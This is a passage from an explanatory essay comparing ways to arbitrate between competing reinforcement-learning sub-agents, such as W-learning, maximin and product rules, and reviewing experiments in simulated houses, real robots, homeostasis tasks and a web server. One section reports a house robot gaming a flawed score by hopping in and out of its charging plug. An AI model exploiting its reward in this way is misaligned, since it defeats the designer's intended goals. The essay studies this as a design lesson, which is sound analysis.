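Action 4 is far better overall. It almost fully satisfies two sub-agents and fully satisfies a third, while the fourth loses 1 point. Under every other action, three sub-agents lose 1 point each. But the worst loss is 1 for every action, so the smallest-worst-loss rule ranks them equally. Negotiated W-learning does no better. If it starts with sub-agent 4 in the lead, sub-agent 3 loses 1, takes over and keeps control. With a random starting leader and random tie-breaking, the robot takes action 4 only a quarter of the time.

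*A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, by Chen and Hooker, covers a criterion called leximax that can break ties. It compares the worst-off first, then the second worst-off, and so on. If we compare losses the same way, action 4 wins, because its second-largest loss is 0.01 and every other action's is 1. But the tie depends on the exact numbers. If sub-agent 3 valued action 3 at 1.01 instead of 1, action 4 would have a worst loss of 1.01 and action 3 a worst loss of 1. Both the original rule and leximax would then select action 3, and three sub-agents would lose everything to save the fourth from a loss only 0.01 larger than theirs.

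A softer version of the worst loss handles this case. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) scores whole policies with a formula whose behaviour depends on a smoothness parameter μ. As μ approaches zero, only the worst objective matters, and as μ grows, the formula approaches a weighted sum. For a single action, the same idea gives a score to minimise:

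μ · log Σᵢ exp(lossᵢ/μ)

With μ = 1, this rule picks action 1 in the seven-agent table, as the worst-loss rule does, and action 4 in the four-agent table, as the total rule does, even with the 1.01. The number of sub-agents that lose now matters, but only weakly, since it would take about 3,450 sub-agents losing 2 points each to outweigh one losing 10. However, the designer has to choose μ, and because μ has the same units as the rewards, a good value for one robot may be a poor one for another.

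### Helping whoever has least

Another way to protect a minority is to take the action under which the worst-off sub-agent does best. This is the maximin principle of the political philosopher John Rawls. For the robot, it means taking the action with the largest minᵢ Qᵢ(x,a).

Suppose there is dirt one step north and no fire in sight. The dirt sub-agent values north at 1 and south at 0.36, while the fire sub-agent values north at 0.01 and south at 0.02. Maximin sends the robot south, because the lowest value is then 0.02 instead of 0.01. The sub-agent with the least to gain controls the robot for as long as there is no fire. Under the smallest-worst-loss rule, the fire sub-agent would lose 0.01 from going north and the dirt sub-agent would lose 0.64 from going south, so the robot would go north and pick up the dirt.

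Measuring losses from the wrong starting point brings this problem back. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, describe Chebyshev scalarisation, which selects the action with the smallest value of:

maxₒ wₒ · |Q(x,a,o) − zₒ|

Here o is an objective, wₒ its weight, and zₒ the best value recorded for that objective plus a small constant. This rule closely resembles the smallest-worst-loss rule, except that zₒ is the same in every state. If the best recorded value is 1 for both dirt and fire and the weights are equal, the fire objective is 0.99 short when the robot goes north and 0.98 short when it goes south, so the robot goes south again. Humphrys's loss avoids this by comparing each action with the best one available in the current state. Shah and Jeewa note that Chebyshev scalarisation isn't guaranteed to converge to a Pareto-optimal solution.

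*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) uses a reference closer to Humphrys's, comparing a policy's return on each objective with the return of the best policy for that objective alone, from the same starting state. In the earlier choice between cleaning and guarding, each specialist policy returned 10 on one goal and nothing on the other, so its worst loss is 10. The (4,4) compromise has a worst loss of 6, so this rule selects it, which no weighted sum could do. If the robot may toss a coin to choose between the specialists, the rule prefers the coin toss, because its expected loss is 5 on each goal.

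Still, a rule based on losses doesn't protect the sub-agent with the least. Humphrys points out that the total rule is indifferent between giving 100 to one sub-agent and nothing to nine others, and giving 10 to all ten. His own smallest-worst-loss rule, which he thinks offers a promising balance between equality and wealth, gives everything to one sub-agent in this example. That sub-agent would lose 90 from the equal split, while each of the others would lose only 10 from the unequal one. Maximin chooses the equal split. Humphrys might reply that he only wants each part of a robot to be able to take control when it really needs to, and isn't trying to be fair to the parts. That is a reasonable aim unless the sub-agents stand for different people.

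Maximin works better when every objective can be improved. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) uses it to choose what a language model writes. The model generates several candidates for the next block of text, and a separate value function for each objective, such as helpfulness or safety, predicts the final reward. The algorithm then looks for the weights that minimize the candidates' weighted value, which shifts weight to the worst-served objective, and selects the candidate that scores highest under those weights. In tests with up to ten objectives, it achieved better worst-case rewards than the baselines. One setting determines whether the weights stay nearly equal or settle mostly on one objective. If they settle mostly on one, an objective on which every candidate scored badly would get most of the weight even if no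 candidate could improve it, much like the fire sub-agent in a house without a fire.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Multiplying the sub-agents' values for each action also penalises low values, but less strictly than maximin. Humphrys adapts the idea from John Grefenstette, who multiplied the strengths that different rules gave to each action. If two sub-agents value going right at 0.9 and 0.8, and going left at 0.4 and 0.9, the products are 0.72 and 0.36, so the robot goes right.

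Multiplying the sub-agents' values gives a meaningless score when some values are negative. Suppose three sub-agents each value four actions at 0.9, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.9, while a fourth values them at 0, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.1. The products are 0, 0.0001, 0.0016 and −0.0729. The third action has the highest product because its four minus signs cancel, so the robot takes it even though every sub-agent values it negatively. The first action scores zero because the fourth sub-agent values it at 0, although that sub-agent could gain at most 0.1 from any action.

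Making all rewards positive removes the minus signs, but values near zero can still veto an action. The product can even abandon a minority goal that a plain total would serve:

| | Action 1 | Each of actions 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent 1 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Each of sub-agents 2 to 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Product | 0.0025 | 0.0027 |

A product depends on the ratios between values. Moving from action 1 to action 2 divides sub-agent 1's value by 25 but triples each of the other three, which multiplies the product by 27/25, so action 2 wins. If we add 1 to every number in the table, the products become 4.66 and 2.42, and action 1 wins. Adding a constant to a sub-agent's rewards doesn't change which action it prefers or how much it loses under the other one, but here it determines whether the minority goal survives. A designer who uses a product therefore needs to know what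 a value of zero means for each goal.

The total, the product and maximin all belong to a family of formulas from economics, the generalised p-mean, which raises each value to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. It ranks options by total value at p = 1, by the product of the values as p approaches 0, and by the lowest value as p falls towards −∞. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, warn that the best policy can depend heavily on p. They compute a set of policies that approximately covers the whole range of p, so that people can compare actual policies before choosing one. If an arbitrator has to act at every step, someone must make that choice in advance.

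The table shows what five rules do in four of the cases above.

| Rule | Six against one | Diversion in state x | Four-way conflict | 100 for one, or 10 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest single value | Action 1 | Action 1 | Tie | 100 for one |
| Highest total | Action 2 | Action 2 | Action 4 | Tie |
| Smallest worst loss | Action 1 | Action 2 | Tie | 100 for one |
| Maximin | Action 1 | Action 2 | Tie | 10 each |
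| Product | Action 1 | Action 2 | Tie | 10 each |

Only the total rule finds action 4 in the four-way conflict, and only the total rule abandons the lone sub-agent in the first column.

### Actions that no sub-agent proposed

W-learning and the Deep W-Networks in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation in Autonomous Systems* are winner-take-all methods, meaning that they always execute some sub-agent's first choice. The highest-single-value rule has the same effect, because the largest number in the table always belongs to some sub-agent's favourite action. The total and smallest-worst-loss rules compare all the actions, so they can select a compromise that was no sub-agent's first choice.

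Suppose dirt lies three squares north of the house robot and a fire three squares east, each is worth 1, and the sub-agents can sense distance. The robot can move diagonally, so a step north or north-east leaves the dirt two squares away. If the dirt sub-agent proposes north and the fire sub-agent proposes east, a winner-take-all method delays the loser by one step, a loss of 0.144. A search through all nine actions finds north-east, which delays neither. After that step, no single move brings the robot closer to both, so it has to choose.

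A compromise usually requires the sub-agents to share actions. Otherwise the robot would have to try every action in every state and record how much each sub-agent lost. Humphrys wants the robot to be able to compromise but not to do it every time, since a robot that always compromised would finish nothing. Under the smallest-worst-loss rule, a sub-agent can still get its exact preferred action if every alternative would cause it a large enough loss.

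Averaging the proposed actions rarely works. If one sub-agent proposes going north and another south, the average is to stay put, which may serve neither. Averaging makes more sense for quantities such as wheel speed.

### Majority rule and liberal democracy

Humphrys compares the total rules to simple majority rule, in which the majority can ignore minority rights. He compares W-learning to a liberal democracy, where one person's hardship can change the law for everyone, and the highest-single-value rule to anarchy, where the strong never compromise. In an authoritarian system, the same sub-agent would win in every state. He recommends liberal democracy for parts of a mind and offers no view on human societies.

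The comparison is unfair to the total rule, which can protect a minority goal if the minority values it enough. In the seven-agent table, action 2 would win a vote by six to one however strongly sub-agent 1 preferred action 1. Under the total rule, action 1 would win if sub-agent 1 valued it at 13 instead of 10. The value needed rises as the majority grows.

Comparing the smallest-worst-loss rule to liberal democracy also makes the rule look better than it is. Liberal democracies usually protect particular rights, such as a fair trial, however much someone else would gain by violating them, whereas this rule guarantees no sub-agent anything in particular. It favors whichever sub-agent has the most to lose at the moment, which may be the one that already has the most, as in the earlier choice between 100 for one sub-agent and 10 for each.

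### Do crises come one at a time?

Humphrys defends his rule against the four-way conflict by arguing that such conflicts should be rare. A state that is crucial to one sub-agent will usually be ordinary for the others, so the robot can protect that sub-agent's goal without ruining the rest.

This is plausible when there are few sub-agents and their crises are rare and unrelated. If each of eight sub-agents faces a crisis in 1% of states, independently of the others, only about 3.5% of the states with any crisis have more than one. The share rises to 33% if each faces a crisis in 10% of states, and to 23% if there are 50 sub-agents, each facing a crisis in 1% of states.

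Crises in a real house are unlikely to be independent. A robot that spends an hour fighting a large fire will finish with a low battery and a dirty floor, because its other goals become more urgent while it deals with the fire. Some simultaneous crises are harmless, since one action may resolve them all. Humphrys's simulated house is a poor test of these effects because, as he notes, a sub-agent there can almost always recover within a few steps of losing the competition to choose an action.

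The robot doesn't necessarily have to give way to every crisis, even if crises come one at a time. Suppose the seven-agent table shows the payoffs for one day, and each day a different sub-agent has 10 at stake. Over a week, the smallest-worst-loss rule gives every sub-agent 10 + 6 × 3 = 28, while the total rule gives every sub-agent 0 + 6 × 5 = 30. All seven do better under the total rule, even though each gets 0 on the day it has 10 at stake, because each is in the minority on only one day.

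The result changes if a sub-agent that gets nothing on its crucial day can never earn again. Under the total rule, the first sub-agent to face its crucial day still gets nothing, because the rule counts only that day's payoffs. The next day, only five sub-agents oppose the one in crisis, and the totals tie at 25. If ties go to the sub-agent in crisis, the six survivors collect 30 each by the end of the week, for a total of 180. Under the smallest-worst-loss rule, all seven keep earning and collect a total of 196.

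## Do competing sub-agents outperform a single learner in experiments?

In Humphrys's simulated house, the best set of competing sub-agents scored nearly three times as many points as a single learner trained directly on the score. But on a real robot in Ilmenau, Germany, a single learner outscored every version of W-learning. Tests with larger neural networks have also given mixed results. The results differ partly because experimenters tuned some designs more than others. Most of the scores are also totals over all goals, which can be high even if the robot neglects one of them.

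### Scores in the simulated house

Humphrys made the 15-by-15 house hard to predict. It has three entrances and two inner walls, and the layout changes at random every 700 steps. A person in the house drops dirt every three steps until there are five pieces on the floor. A fire has a 1 in 70 chance of starting at each step, and fires spread by one square every ten steps. The robot has no memory and senses objects only within a small radius. It can't see through walls, but it can detect smoke behind them.

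Humphrys ran each finished robot for 20,000 steps, through about 30 houses, and scored it with the global reward. The competing designs had eight sub-agents instead of the five in hierarchical Q-learning. One of the extra sub-agents got a reward for losing sight of a wall, which made the robot wander through open areas. Another got one for keeping a wall in the same direction, and the third for identifying a person.

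| Design | Does it learn from the global reward? | Sub-agents | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Q-learner | Yes | None | 6.285 |
| Hand-written program | No learning | None | 8.612 |
| W-learning, partial states | No | 8 | 13.446 |
| Hierarchical Q-learning | Only the switch does | 5 | 13.641 |
| W-learning, full states | No | 8 | 14.871 |
| Highest single value | No | 8 | 15.313 |
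| Negotiated W-learning | No | 8 | 18.212 |

The hand-written program was the best of several that Humphrys tried. It followed a strict ranking: go towards smoke, otherwise deal with people, otherwise empty a full bag, otherwise collect dirt. Every design with sub-agents beat it by at least 4.8 points, which supports his view that a good policy has to interleave the goals. The single Q-learner did worse than the program even though both chose actions from the same current readings, so the Q-learner had missed better policies that those readings allowed.

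Negotiated W-learning beat the single learner by 11.9 points. Hierarchical Q-learning, whose switch learns from the global reward, beat it by 7.4. This suggests that most of the improvement came from splitting up the learning problem, and that a designer could get that part while keeping the global reward. W-learning on partial states, which doesn't use the global reward, scored slightly lower than hierarchical Q-learning.

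The four competing designs make the cleanest comparison because they had the same eight sub-agents and differed mainly in the arbitrator's rule. As we would expect, full states beat partial states, and negotiation, which calculates the losses exactly, beat both.

It is more surprising that the highest-single-value rule beat both forms of learned W-learning, since it can't make small concessions. Humphrys thinks concessions seldom mattered in this house. In his diversion example, refusing a concession cuts the other sub-agent's value from 0.9 to 0. In the house, two actions that are almost equally good for one sub-agent are usually moves in neighbouring directions, so refusing would only cut the other's value to something like 0.8. He expects the rule to do worse in a world where concessions matter more.

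### How fair was the comparison?

The sizes of the eight sub-agents' rewards affect how strongly each one competes. Humphrys chose them with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly recombines and alters its most successful candidates. It ran for 30 generations with a population of 60 and favoured the candidates with the highest global score, although the sub-agents themselves never learned from that score. For the single learner, Humphrys adjusted only the network and the amount of training on stored experience.

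The search ran about 1,800 tests for each competing design. Negotiated W-learning needed no new learning between tests, so at 20,000 steps per test its search took about 36 million simulated steps. The single learner trained for 140,000 steps before its 20,000-step test. In 36 million steps, Humphrys could have trained and tested 225 versions of the single learner with different rewards or discount factors.

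Humphrys raises this objection himself and replies that he used an automated search only to compare every design on one scale, and that a designer could instead watch the robot and adjust the sub-agents by hand. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't make the scores comparable. A single learner might also score higher if it trained on rewards that differed from the score, and Humphrys did not run a similar search for it.

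However, part of the imbalance reflects a real advantage of sub-agents. Doubling all of a sub-agent's rewards doubles its Q-values, so the search could rescale the same Q-values for every candidate. A single learner has to relearn whenever the balance between its rewards changes.

The discount factor also put the single learner at a disadvantage. The score counted every point equally, whenever it was earned, but the learner used γ = 0.6. If a fire was six moves away, the 5 points for putting it out were discounted to 5 × 0.6⁵ = 0.39, less than the 1 point for dirt on the next square. The sub-agents had the same discount factor, but the genetic search evaluated them on undiscounted points and could offset some of the effect of discounting by changing the sizes of their rewards.

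Hierarchical Q-learning had a different handicap, because Humphrys gave it only five sub-agents and none of them was for wandering. He kept the number low because each extra sub-agent adds to what the switch must learn. Wandering was probably useful, since the search gave the wandering sub-agent a reward between 0.41 and 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1, in all four competing designs. Hierarchical Q-learning might have scored higher with one.

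Chance could explain the smaller differences in score. A test of 20,000 steps should contain about 286 fires, with a standard deviation of about 17. At 5 points per fire, this variation could shift a score by about 0.4 points per 100 steps. The gap of 0.2 between hierarchical Q-learning and W-learning on partial states is therefore almost no evidence of a real difference, and the gap of 0.4 between full-state W-learning and the highest-single-value rule is only slightly stronger evidence.

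The reported result is also the best one from the search, so it is likely to be a lucky one. If 1,800 robots were equally good and their scores varied by 0.4 points, the luckiest would score about 1.4 points above the average. That is too little to explain the competing designs' lead of at least 7 points over the single learner. It also probably doesn't explain Negotiated W-learning's 2.9-point lead over the next-best design, which went through the same search.

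Humphrys examined the spread of scores only in an earlier version of the problem, where the best policy was to hop in and out of the plug. The best robot scored 29.590, and robots with quite different sets of rewards scored nearly as high. This suggests that the search did not depend on finding one exact combination. Some of those sets were equivalent, though, because multiplying all eight rewards by the same number leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged.

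The single learner used nine networks, one for each action, and they were tiny by current standards. Each had 57 inputs and 10 hidden units, so the nine together had about 5,300 adjustable numbers. Humphrys found that a small number of hidden units worked best, but he lacked the normalisation and training methods that Nauman and colleagues needed to make larger networks useful. His experiment is therefore good evidence that a small network of the 1990s failed at this task, but much weaker evidence about single learners in general.

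Humphrys also left several rules untested, including the highest-total rule and the smallest-worst-loss rule. He expected the latter to beat Negotiated W-learning. We therefore can't judge from the house scores whether limiting the worst loss works better than maximising the total. He does cite a 1993 study by Whitehead, Karlsson and Tenenberg, in which the highest-total and highest-single-value rules performed about equally well and both beat a single Q-learner.

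### A real robot on which the single learner won

In *Behavior Coordination for a Mobile Visuo-Motor System in an Augmented Real-World Environment*, Surmeli and Gross (2002) tested W-learning on a Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors and a 360-degree camera. The robot drove through a maze with wooden obstacles and projected patches of colour, choosing among three speeds and three steering angles.

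The three sub-agents had different rewards. The obstacle sub-agent lost 8 points when something was very close and otherwise earned more for driving fast and straight. The thirst sub-agent earned points when blue appeared in the lowest part of the camera image, and the escape sub-agent lost points when red appeared there. The single learner received all three sub-agents' inputs and the sum of their rewards.

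All the learners used Sarsa, which is like Q-learning but updates a value using the action the robot takes next instead of the best available one. Each learner grouped similar sensor readings to keep the number of states manageable. The single learner had 50 groups and the sub-agents had 15 each, so the two designs had about the same capacity.

The robot started from seven places and drove until it hit something or had taken 51 steps. For each run, Surmeli and Gross calculated the average reward per step from each start and added up the seven averages.

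| Design | Reward (standard deviation) | Steps driven, out of 357 |
|---|---|---|
| Single learner | 6.6 (4.3) | 239 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 2.3 (3.4) | 193 |
| Highest total | 1.9 (3.1) | 255 |
| W-learning | 1.3 (2.5) | 211 |
| W-learning, full states | −0.7 (1.9) | 134 |
| Obstacle sub-agent alone | −3.9 (4.8) | 292 |
| Escape sub-agent alone | −7.2 (6.0) | 137 |
| Thirst sub-agent alone | −8.4 (8.0) | 184 |
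| Random actions | −23.9 (9.1) | 100 |

Every way of combining the sub-agents beat every sub-agent on its own, so the coordination worked, but the single learner beat every combination. If the standard deviations describe ten independent runs, its lead of 4.3 over Negotiated W-learning is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably real. The difference between Negotiated W-learning and the highest-total rule is far too small to matter. W-learning did worse with full states here, although it had done better with them in Humphrys's house experiment.

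One reason Surmeli and Gross give for the result is that the single learner could use all the inputs together as landmarks. A sub-agent that senses only blue, for example, can't use a nearby red patch to work out where it is. Another reason is that the single learner's values covered whole sequences of actions, including the difficulty of getting from one subgoal to the next. W-learning took only the current situation into account, and the winning sub-agent had planned only for its own goal. For example, the thirst sub-agent's route to the blue patch might leave the robot facing an obstacle, but its values would not include the added difficulty of reaching the next subgoal.

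They also blame the sub-agents' fixed weights. Different weights gave better behaviour in different parts of the maze, but W-learning had to use the same weights everywhere. The single learner, trained on the total reward, could adjust the balance between goals from state to state.

The two experiments may have produced different results because their problems differed in size. Humphrys's single learner had 1.2 million possible states, while the one in Ilmenau had to learn values for only 50 groups of readings. A single learner can benefit from seeing the whole problem when the problem is small enough to learn. The scoring also favoured different designs. Both single learners trained on the quantity that the experimenters measured, apart from the discounting in the house experiment. But in the house, the genetic search had also tuned the competing sub-agents to that quantity.

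### Keeping four needs in balance

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) provides a much better controlled comparison. The task is homeostasis, or keeping internal levels such as blood sugar near a target. A simulated agent on a grid has four internal levels, and each rises when the agent visits places with the matching resource. Every level starts at 0.5, has a target of 5 and falls by 0.004 per step. The agent sees the resources on the nine squares around it and knows its own levels. It has 30,000 steps and must learn while its levels are falling.

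Dulberg and colleagues compared a single deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values and trains on stored experience, with a design that had a separate deep Q-network for each need and combined them with the highest-total rule. Each design had 1.09 million parameters in total, with the same learning rate and the same memory. Both used a discount factor of 0.5 because it was the best value they found for the single network. Every sub-agent received the full input, so none had the smaller state spaces that helped Humphrys's robots.

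The clearest difference was in exploration. Both designs began by choosing actions at random and then reduced the share of random actions to 1%. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this transition from 1 to 10,000 steps. The single network did better with a longer transition. The length made almost no difference to the sub-agents, which did at least as well as the best single networks even with a one-step transition.

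Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between sub-agents makes the agent explore. When the food sub-agent has the most influence, the agent goes to places the water sub-agent would not have chosen, and the water sub-agent learns from what happens there. This addresses the failure described earlier in which a learner stops exploring before it finds a rare reward. It would help less if no sub-agent's goal led the agent near that reward.

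The sub-agents also learned faster. In runs where exploration declined gradually over 5,000 steps, they reached stable levels before the single network, which overshot its targets.

To test robustness, Dulberg and colleagues fixed the fourth level at 20, far above anything the networks had encountered, halfway through training. The sub-agents kept the other three levels stable, but the single network's control of them deteriorated and did not clearly recover.

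Part of this difference may come from the reward formulas. If d is the distance between a need's level and its target, a sub-agent's reward is the fall in d² for its own need. The single network's reward is the fall in the square root of the sum of d⁴ over all four needs, which is not the sum of the sub-agents' rewards. The table shows what each design receives for the same improvement.

| Improvement | Sub-agent's reward | Single network's reward |
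|---|---|---|
| One d falls from 4 to 3 while the other three are 1 | 7 | 6.93 |
| One d falls from 1 to 0 while the others are 4, 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.03 |
| One d falls from 2 to 1 while the others are 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The same, but with the fourth level fixed at 20 | 3 | 0.03 |

Fixing the fourth level at 20 makes its distance 15, and 15⁴ is 50,625, which makes up most of the sum under the square root. Dulberg and colleagues point out that the fixed level produces no reward, since it never changes. But under their formula, it cuts the reward for improving another level from 3 to 0.033, about 90 times less. The other three needs become minority goals in the single network's reward, even though the needs themselves haven't changed.

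This is an example of a combined reward losing goals, but it doesn't show that one network can't serve those goals. The fall in the plain sum of d² would have been a better control reward, because the network would still have received 3 for the same improvement. Some of the sub-agents' robustness may still be genuine, because the fourth level never affects the first three sub-agents' rewards and they could learn to ignore it.

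*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a longer study of homeostasis, compared the two designs in various environments. Sub-agents again explored without added randomness and coped better when the environment changed. They also maintained their levels better than single networks as the number of conflicting needs increased. The paper attributes these advantages to exploration and more efficient internal representations. Both studies support separate learners, but the 2022 experiment combined them by adding their Q-values, so it provides no evidence that W-learning's rule is better than adding.

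### Deep W-Networks on a web server

Hribar and colleagues introduced Deep W-Networks, the neural-network version of W-learning, in 2022. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Optimisation in Autonomous Systems* (Rosero, Cardozo and Dusparic, 2024) reports that researchers had previously tested them only on standard benchmarks such as mountain car, in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley. The older, table-based version of W-learning had already controlled simulated systems such as motorway traffic.

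Rosero and colleagues applied Deep W-Networks to a web server that can change its own configuration while it runs. Every three seconds, the algorithm chose one of 42 configurations, to keep both response time and cost low. The researchers generated artificial costs at random and created some cases in which the fastest configurations were expensive.

The experiment compared the method with a deep Q-network and with ε-greedy, a simpler algorithm that nearly always picks the configuration with the best results so far. Both baselines used the sum of the two rewards. The table shows averages over the last 100 steps, from eight runs. Lower numbers are better, and the last column adds the two averages.

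| Method | Response time | Cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep W-Networks | 0.236 ± 0.120 | 0.168 ± 0.142 | 0.404 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.248 ± 0.041 | 0.139 ± 0.019 | 0.387 |
| ε-greedy | 0.252 ± 0.055 | 0.119 ± 0.000 | 0.371 |

Deep W-Networks had the best response time but the worst cost, and they came last on the sum of the two. Rosero and colleagues acknowledge that the differences are within the uncertainty. The ε-greedy algorithm settled on one configuration after about 70 steps, while Deep W-Networks kept switching between several good ones, which explains their larger variation. The sub-agents learned their own goals. When the response-time policy had sole control, it reduced response time to 0.214, so the combined system gave up some speed to save money.

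This problem was easy for a method that adds the rewards together, because with only 42 options and frequent feedback, ε-greedy could try the configurations and keep the best. Rosero and colleagues see the main benefit of separate goals in adapting to new priorities, but their experiment kept the priorities fixed. They also used common default settings instead of tuning the networks, so a more careful comparison could favour either side.

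### Did the small goals fare any better?

A design can earn a high total reward while neglecting one of its goals. In Humphrys's house, collecting two more pieces of dirt makes up for leaving a stranger unwatched for 20 steps. He argues that his designs scored well because they collected rewards from all the goals, while the single learner followed a cruder policy. He may be right, but he reports only one total for each design, which isn't enough to confirm his explanation. He concedes that a better test would include an explicit penalty for ignoring a goal.

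Fires are rare, but they weighed heavily in this score, so putting them out was not really a minority goal. A large fire subtracts 0.6 points per step, or 60 points per 100 steps. A person who drops a piece of dirt every three steps leaves only about 33 pieces in that time. A robot that ignored fires would therefore almost certainly have a negative score, so even the single learner must have put out many. Watching strangers and returning to the plug were the goals with little weight.

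In three of the four competing designs, the genetic search set the plug sub-agent's reward to only 0.01, which left it with almost no influence. The robot that used W-learning on partial states still met the plug goal because its wandering sub-agent often brought it past the plug. A dedicated sub-agent therefore did not protect this small goal. In a house where wandering rarely led past the plug, the same robot might not have emptied its bag.

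That robot's fire sub-agent had a maximum W-value of 0.078. When the bag wasn't full, the dirt sub-agent's W-value was higher than this for seven of the eight directions in which dirt could appear. The stranger sub-agent's was higher for five of the eight directions in which it could see a known stranger. The robot would therefore usually collect visible dirt, and often follow a stranger, before it dealt with a fire.

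This may have been sensible, since visible dirt takes only a few steps to collect, and the robot easily outscored the program that always put fire first. But it means competition between sub-agents doesn't automatically prioritize a rare goal, even one the designer values five times as much as dirt. The fire sub-agent's W-values were probably low because each averaged over near and distant fires, and over rivals that were sometimes going the same way.

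The single learner could more easily have neglected a goal in the Ilmenau experiment. Driving straight at full speed earned 1.75 points per step, while the single learner averaged 6.6/7 = 0.94, so its score doesn't show that the robot often reached the blue patch. Surmeli and Gross say that the single learner did best on the whole task by doing less than its best on the separate tasks. Besides total reward, they measured how long each robot drove, but a long drive shows only that the robot avoided collisions.

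Dulberg and colleagues also used a total as their main measure, adding up how far each level was from its target. The total is the same whether all four needs are 1 away from their targets or three are on target and the fourth is 4 away. But they also plotted the four levels separately, and the plots show that the sub-agents kept all three remaining needs stable after the disturbance, which is direct evidence that no need was lost. However, the four needs had the same targets and fell at the same rate, so none of them was small or rare.

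Because Rosero and colleagues reported response time and cost separately, we can see that the deep Q-network and ε-greedy traded a little speed for a lower cost. Neither method abandoned a goal. We would expect this when both goals produce feedback at every step and have similar scales. To test Humphrys's claim about minority goals directly, an experimenter would have to make one goal progressively rarer, count how often each design achieved it, and tune the single learner as carefully as the sub-agents.

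## Does setting the sub-agents' strengths bring a global reward back in?

Humphrys's sub-agents learned without a global reward, but his genetic search used one to decide how strongly each one competed. This choice has to be made somehow, because multiplying all of a sub-agent's rewards by 10 leaves its preferred actions unchanged but makes its losses ten times as large, so it wins more often.

Humphrys proved a more exact version for sub-agents with two possible rewards, r when the good event happens and s when it doesn't. When another sub-agent leads, such a sub-agent loses c·(r − s), where c depends on the state and the two competing actions but not on the rewards. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so a sub-agent with rewards of 8 and 5 competes more strongly than one with 2 and 0, which competes more strongly than one with 10 and 9. If the wall-following sub-agent received 1 and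 all the others received 0.001, the house robot would spend its time standing still within sight of a wall.

After changing a reward, a designer has to run the whole competition again. Multiplying the old W-values isn't enough, because the change may alter which sub-agent leads.

With eight sub-agents, the designer has to set seven ratios between their strengths, because multiplying every reward by the same number changes nothing. A weighted sum of eight goals also has seven ratios, so it is natural to object that the strengths are just the weights of a global reward. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* reports a blunt version of this view from Richard Sutton, who said in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

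### Are strengths the same as weights?

Under the highest-total rule, setting the sub-agents' strengths does bring a global reward back in. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) cites a result by Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars about sub-agents that learn the value of what the whole agent actually does. If the arbitrator adds their Q-values with fixed weights, the agent learns the same thing as a single learner trained on the weighted sum of their rewards.

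The smallest-worst-loss rule is different. In the earlier case, one sub-agent would lose 10 from one action and six others would each lose 2 from the alternative. Suppose there are seven such states, with a different sub-agent facing the loss of 10 in each. If the sub-agents have equal strengths, the rule always selects the action that avoids the loss of 10.

No fixed weights make a weighted total do the same. To win its own state, sub-agent i needs 10wᵢ to exceed twice the combined weight of the other six, so wᵢ must be more than a sixth of the total weight. Seven sub-agents can't all have that much. The designer still chooses the strengths, but under the arbitrator's rule they have a different effect from weights in a sum.

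A designer could still write a single reward that reproduces the robot's behaviour, by giving 1 point whenever the robot takes the action the competing sub-agents would have chosen and 0 otherwise. But the designer would first have to find out what the robot should do in every state.

### Tuning by watching the robot

Humphrys concedes part of the objection, since he describes the competing sub-agents as "an adjustable global reward function", but he argues that adjusting one is easier than writing one. A designer may recognise good behaviour without being able to write a formula for it. If the robot is neglecting a goal, the designer can slowly raise the reward of the sub-agent pursuing it until that sub-agent wins the one or two states it really needs. If the designer keeps raising the reward, the sub-agent wins other states too and eventually dominates the robot. The designer decides roughly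 how much influence each goal should have, and the competition determines which states each sub-agent wins.

This is an advantage for goals that come up often, but it helps much less with rare ones, because the designer has to see a goal being neglected before correcting its strength. If a fire starts once every 10,000 steps on average, a designer who watches for 1,000 steps has about a 90% chance of seeing no fire. The robot will then seem well balanced even if its fire sub-agent is far too weak. The designer could start fires in a simulation, but would have to think of the emergency first, as would someone writing a global reward.

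### The robot that hopped in and out of its plug

The flawed score that rewarded hopping at the charging point shows what can go wrong with either approach. In *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot*, Humphrys describes a score that gave 1 point for arriving at the plug, the same as for picking up dirt. A robot could leave the plug and return in two steps, so hopping could earn up to 50 points per 100 steps. The best robot scored less than that because it couldn't ignore fires completely. A large fire took away 1.2 points every two steps, more than the 1 point a hop earned.

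This was hard to predict from the strengths. The plug sub-agent dominated the robot's behaviour even though its reward was 0.34, compared with 1 for fire, 0.93 for dirt and 0.74 for strangers. Humphrys corrected the score by cutting the points for arriving at the plug to 0.1, so that endless hopping would earn at most 5 points per 100 steps.

The flawed score spoiled the robot's behaviour even though it affected only the sub-agents' strengths and none of them had learned from it. A decentralised design therefore doesn't protect against a bad global score if the designer uses that score for tuning. Someone tuning by eye would probably have noticed the hopping within minutes and weakened the plug sub-agent. But someone watching a single learner would have noticed it too, and could have corrected the reward, as Humphrys essentially did.

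The private rewards had flaws too. The plug sub-agent gets a reward for arriving, so if it controlled the robot alone, it would also step away from the plug and come straight back. A reward for being at the plug would make it stay there. In the later robots, competition from the other sub-agents limited this behavior. This suggests that a collection can tolerate some badly written private rewards, as long as the sub-agents' strengths are reasonable.

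### Can an arbitrator avoid comparing strengths?

Tuning is harder when different people wrote the sub-agents. One programmer may give 1 point for success and another 100, without meaning that the second goal matters more. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argue that many methods for combining sub-agents implicitly require their rewards to share a scale. That is a reasonable assumption if all the sub-agents serve the same goal, but a strong one if their goals conflict.

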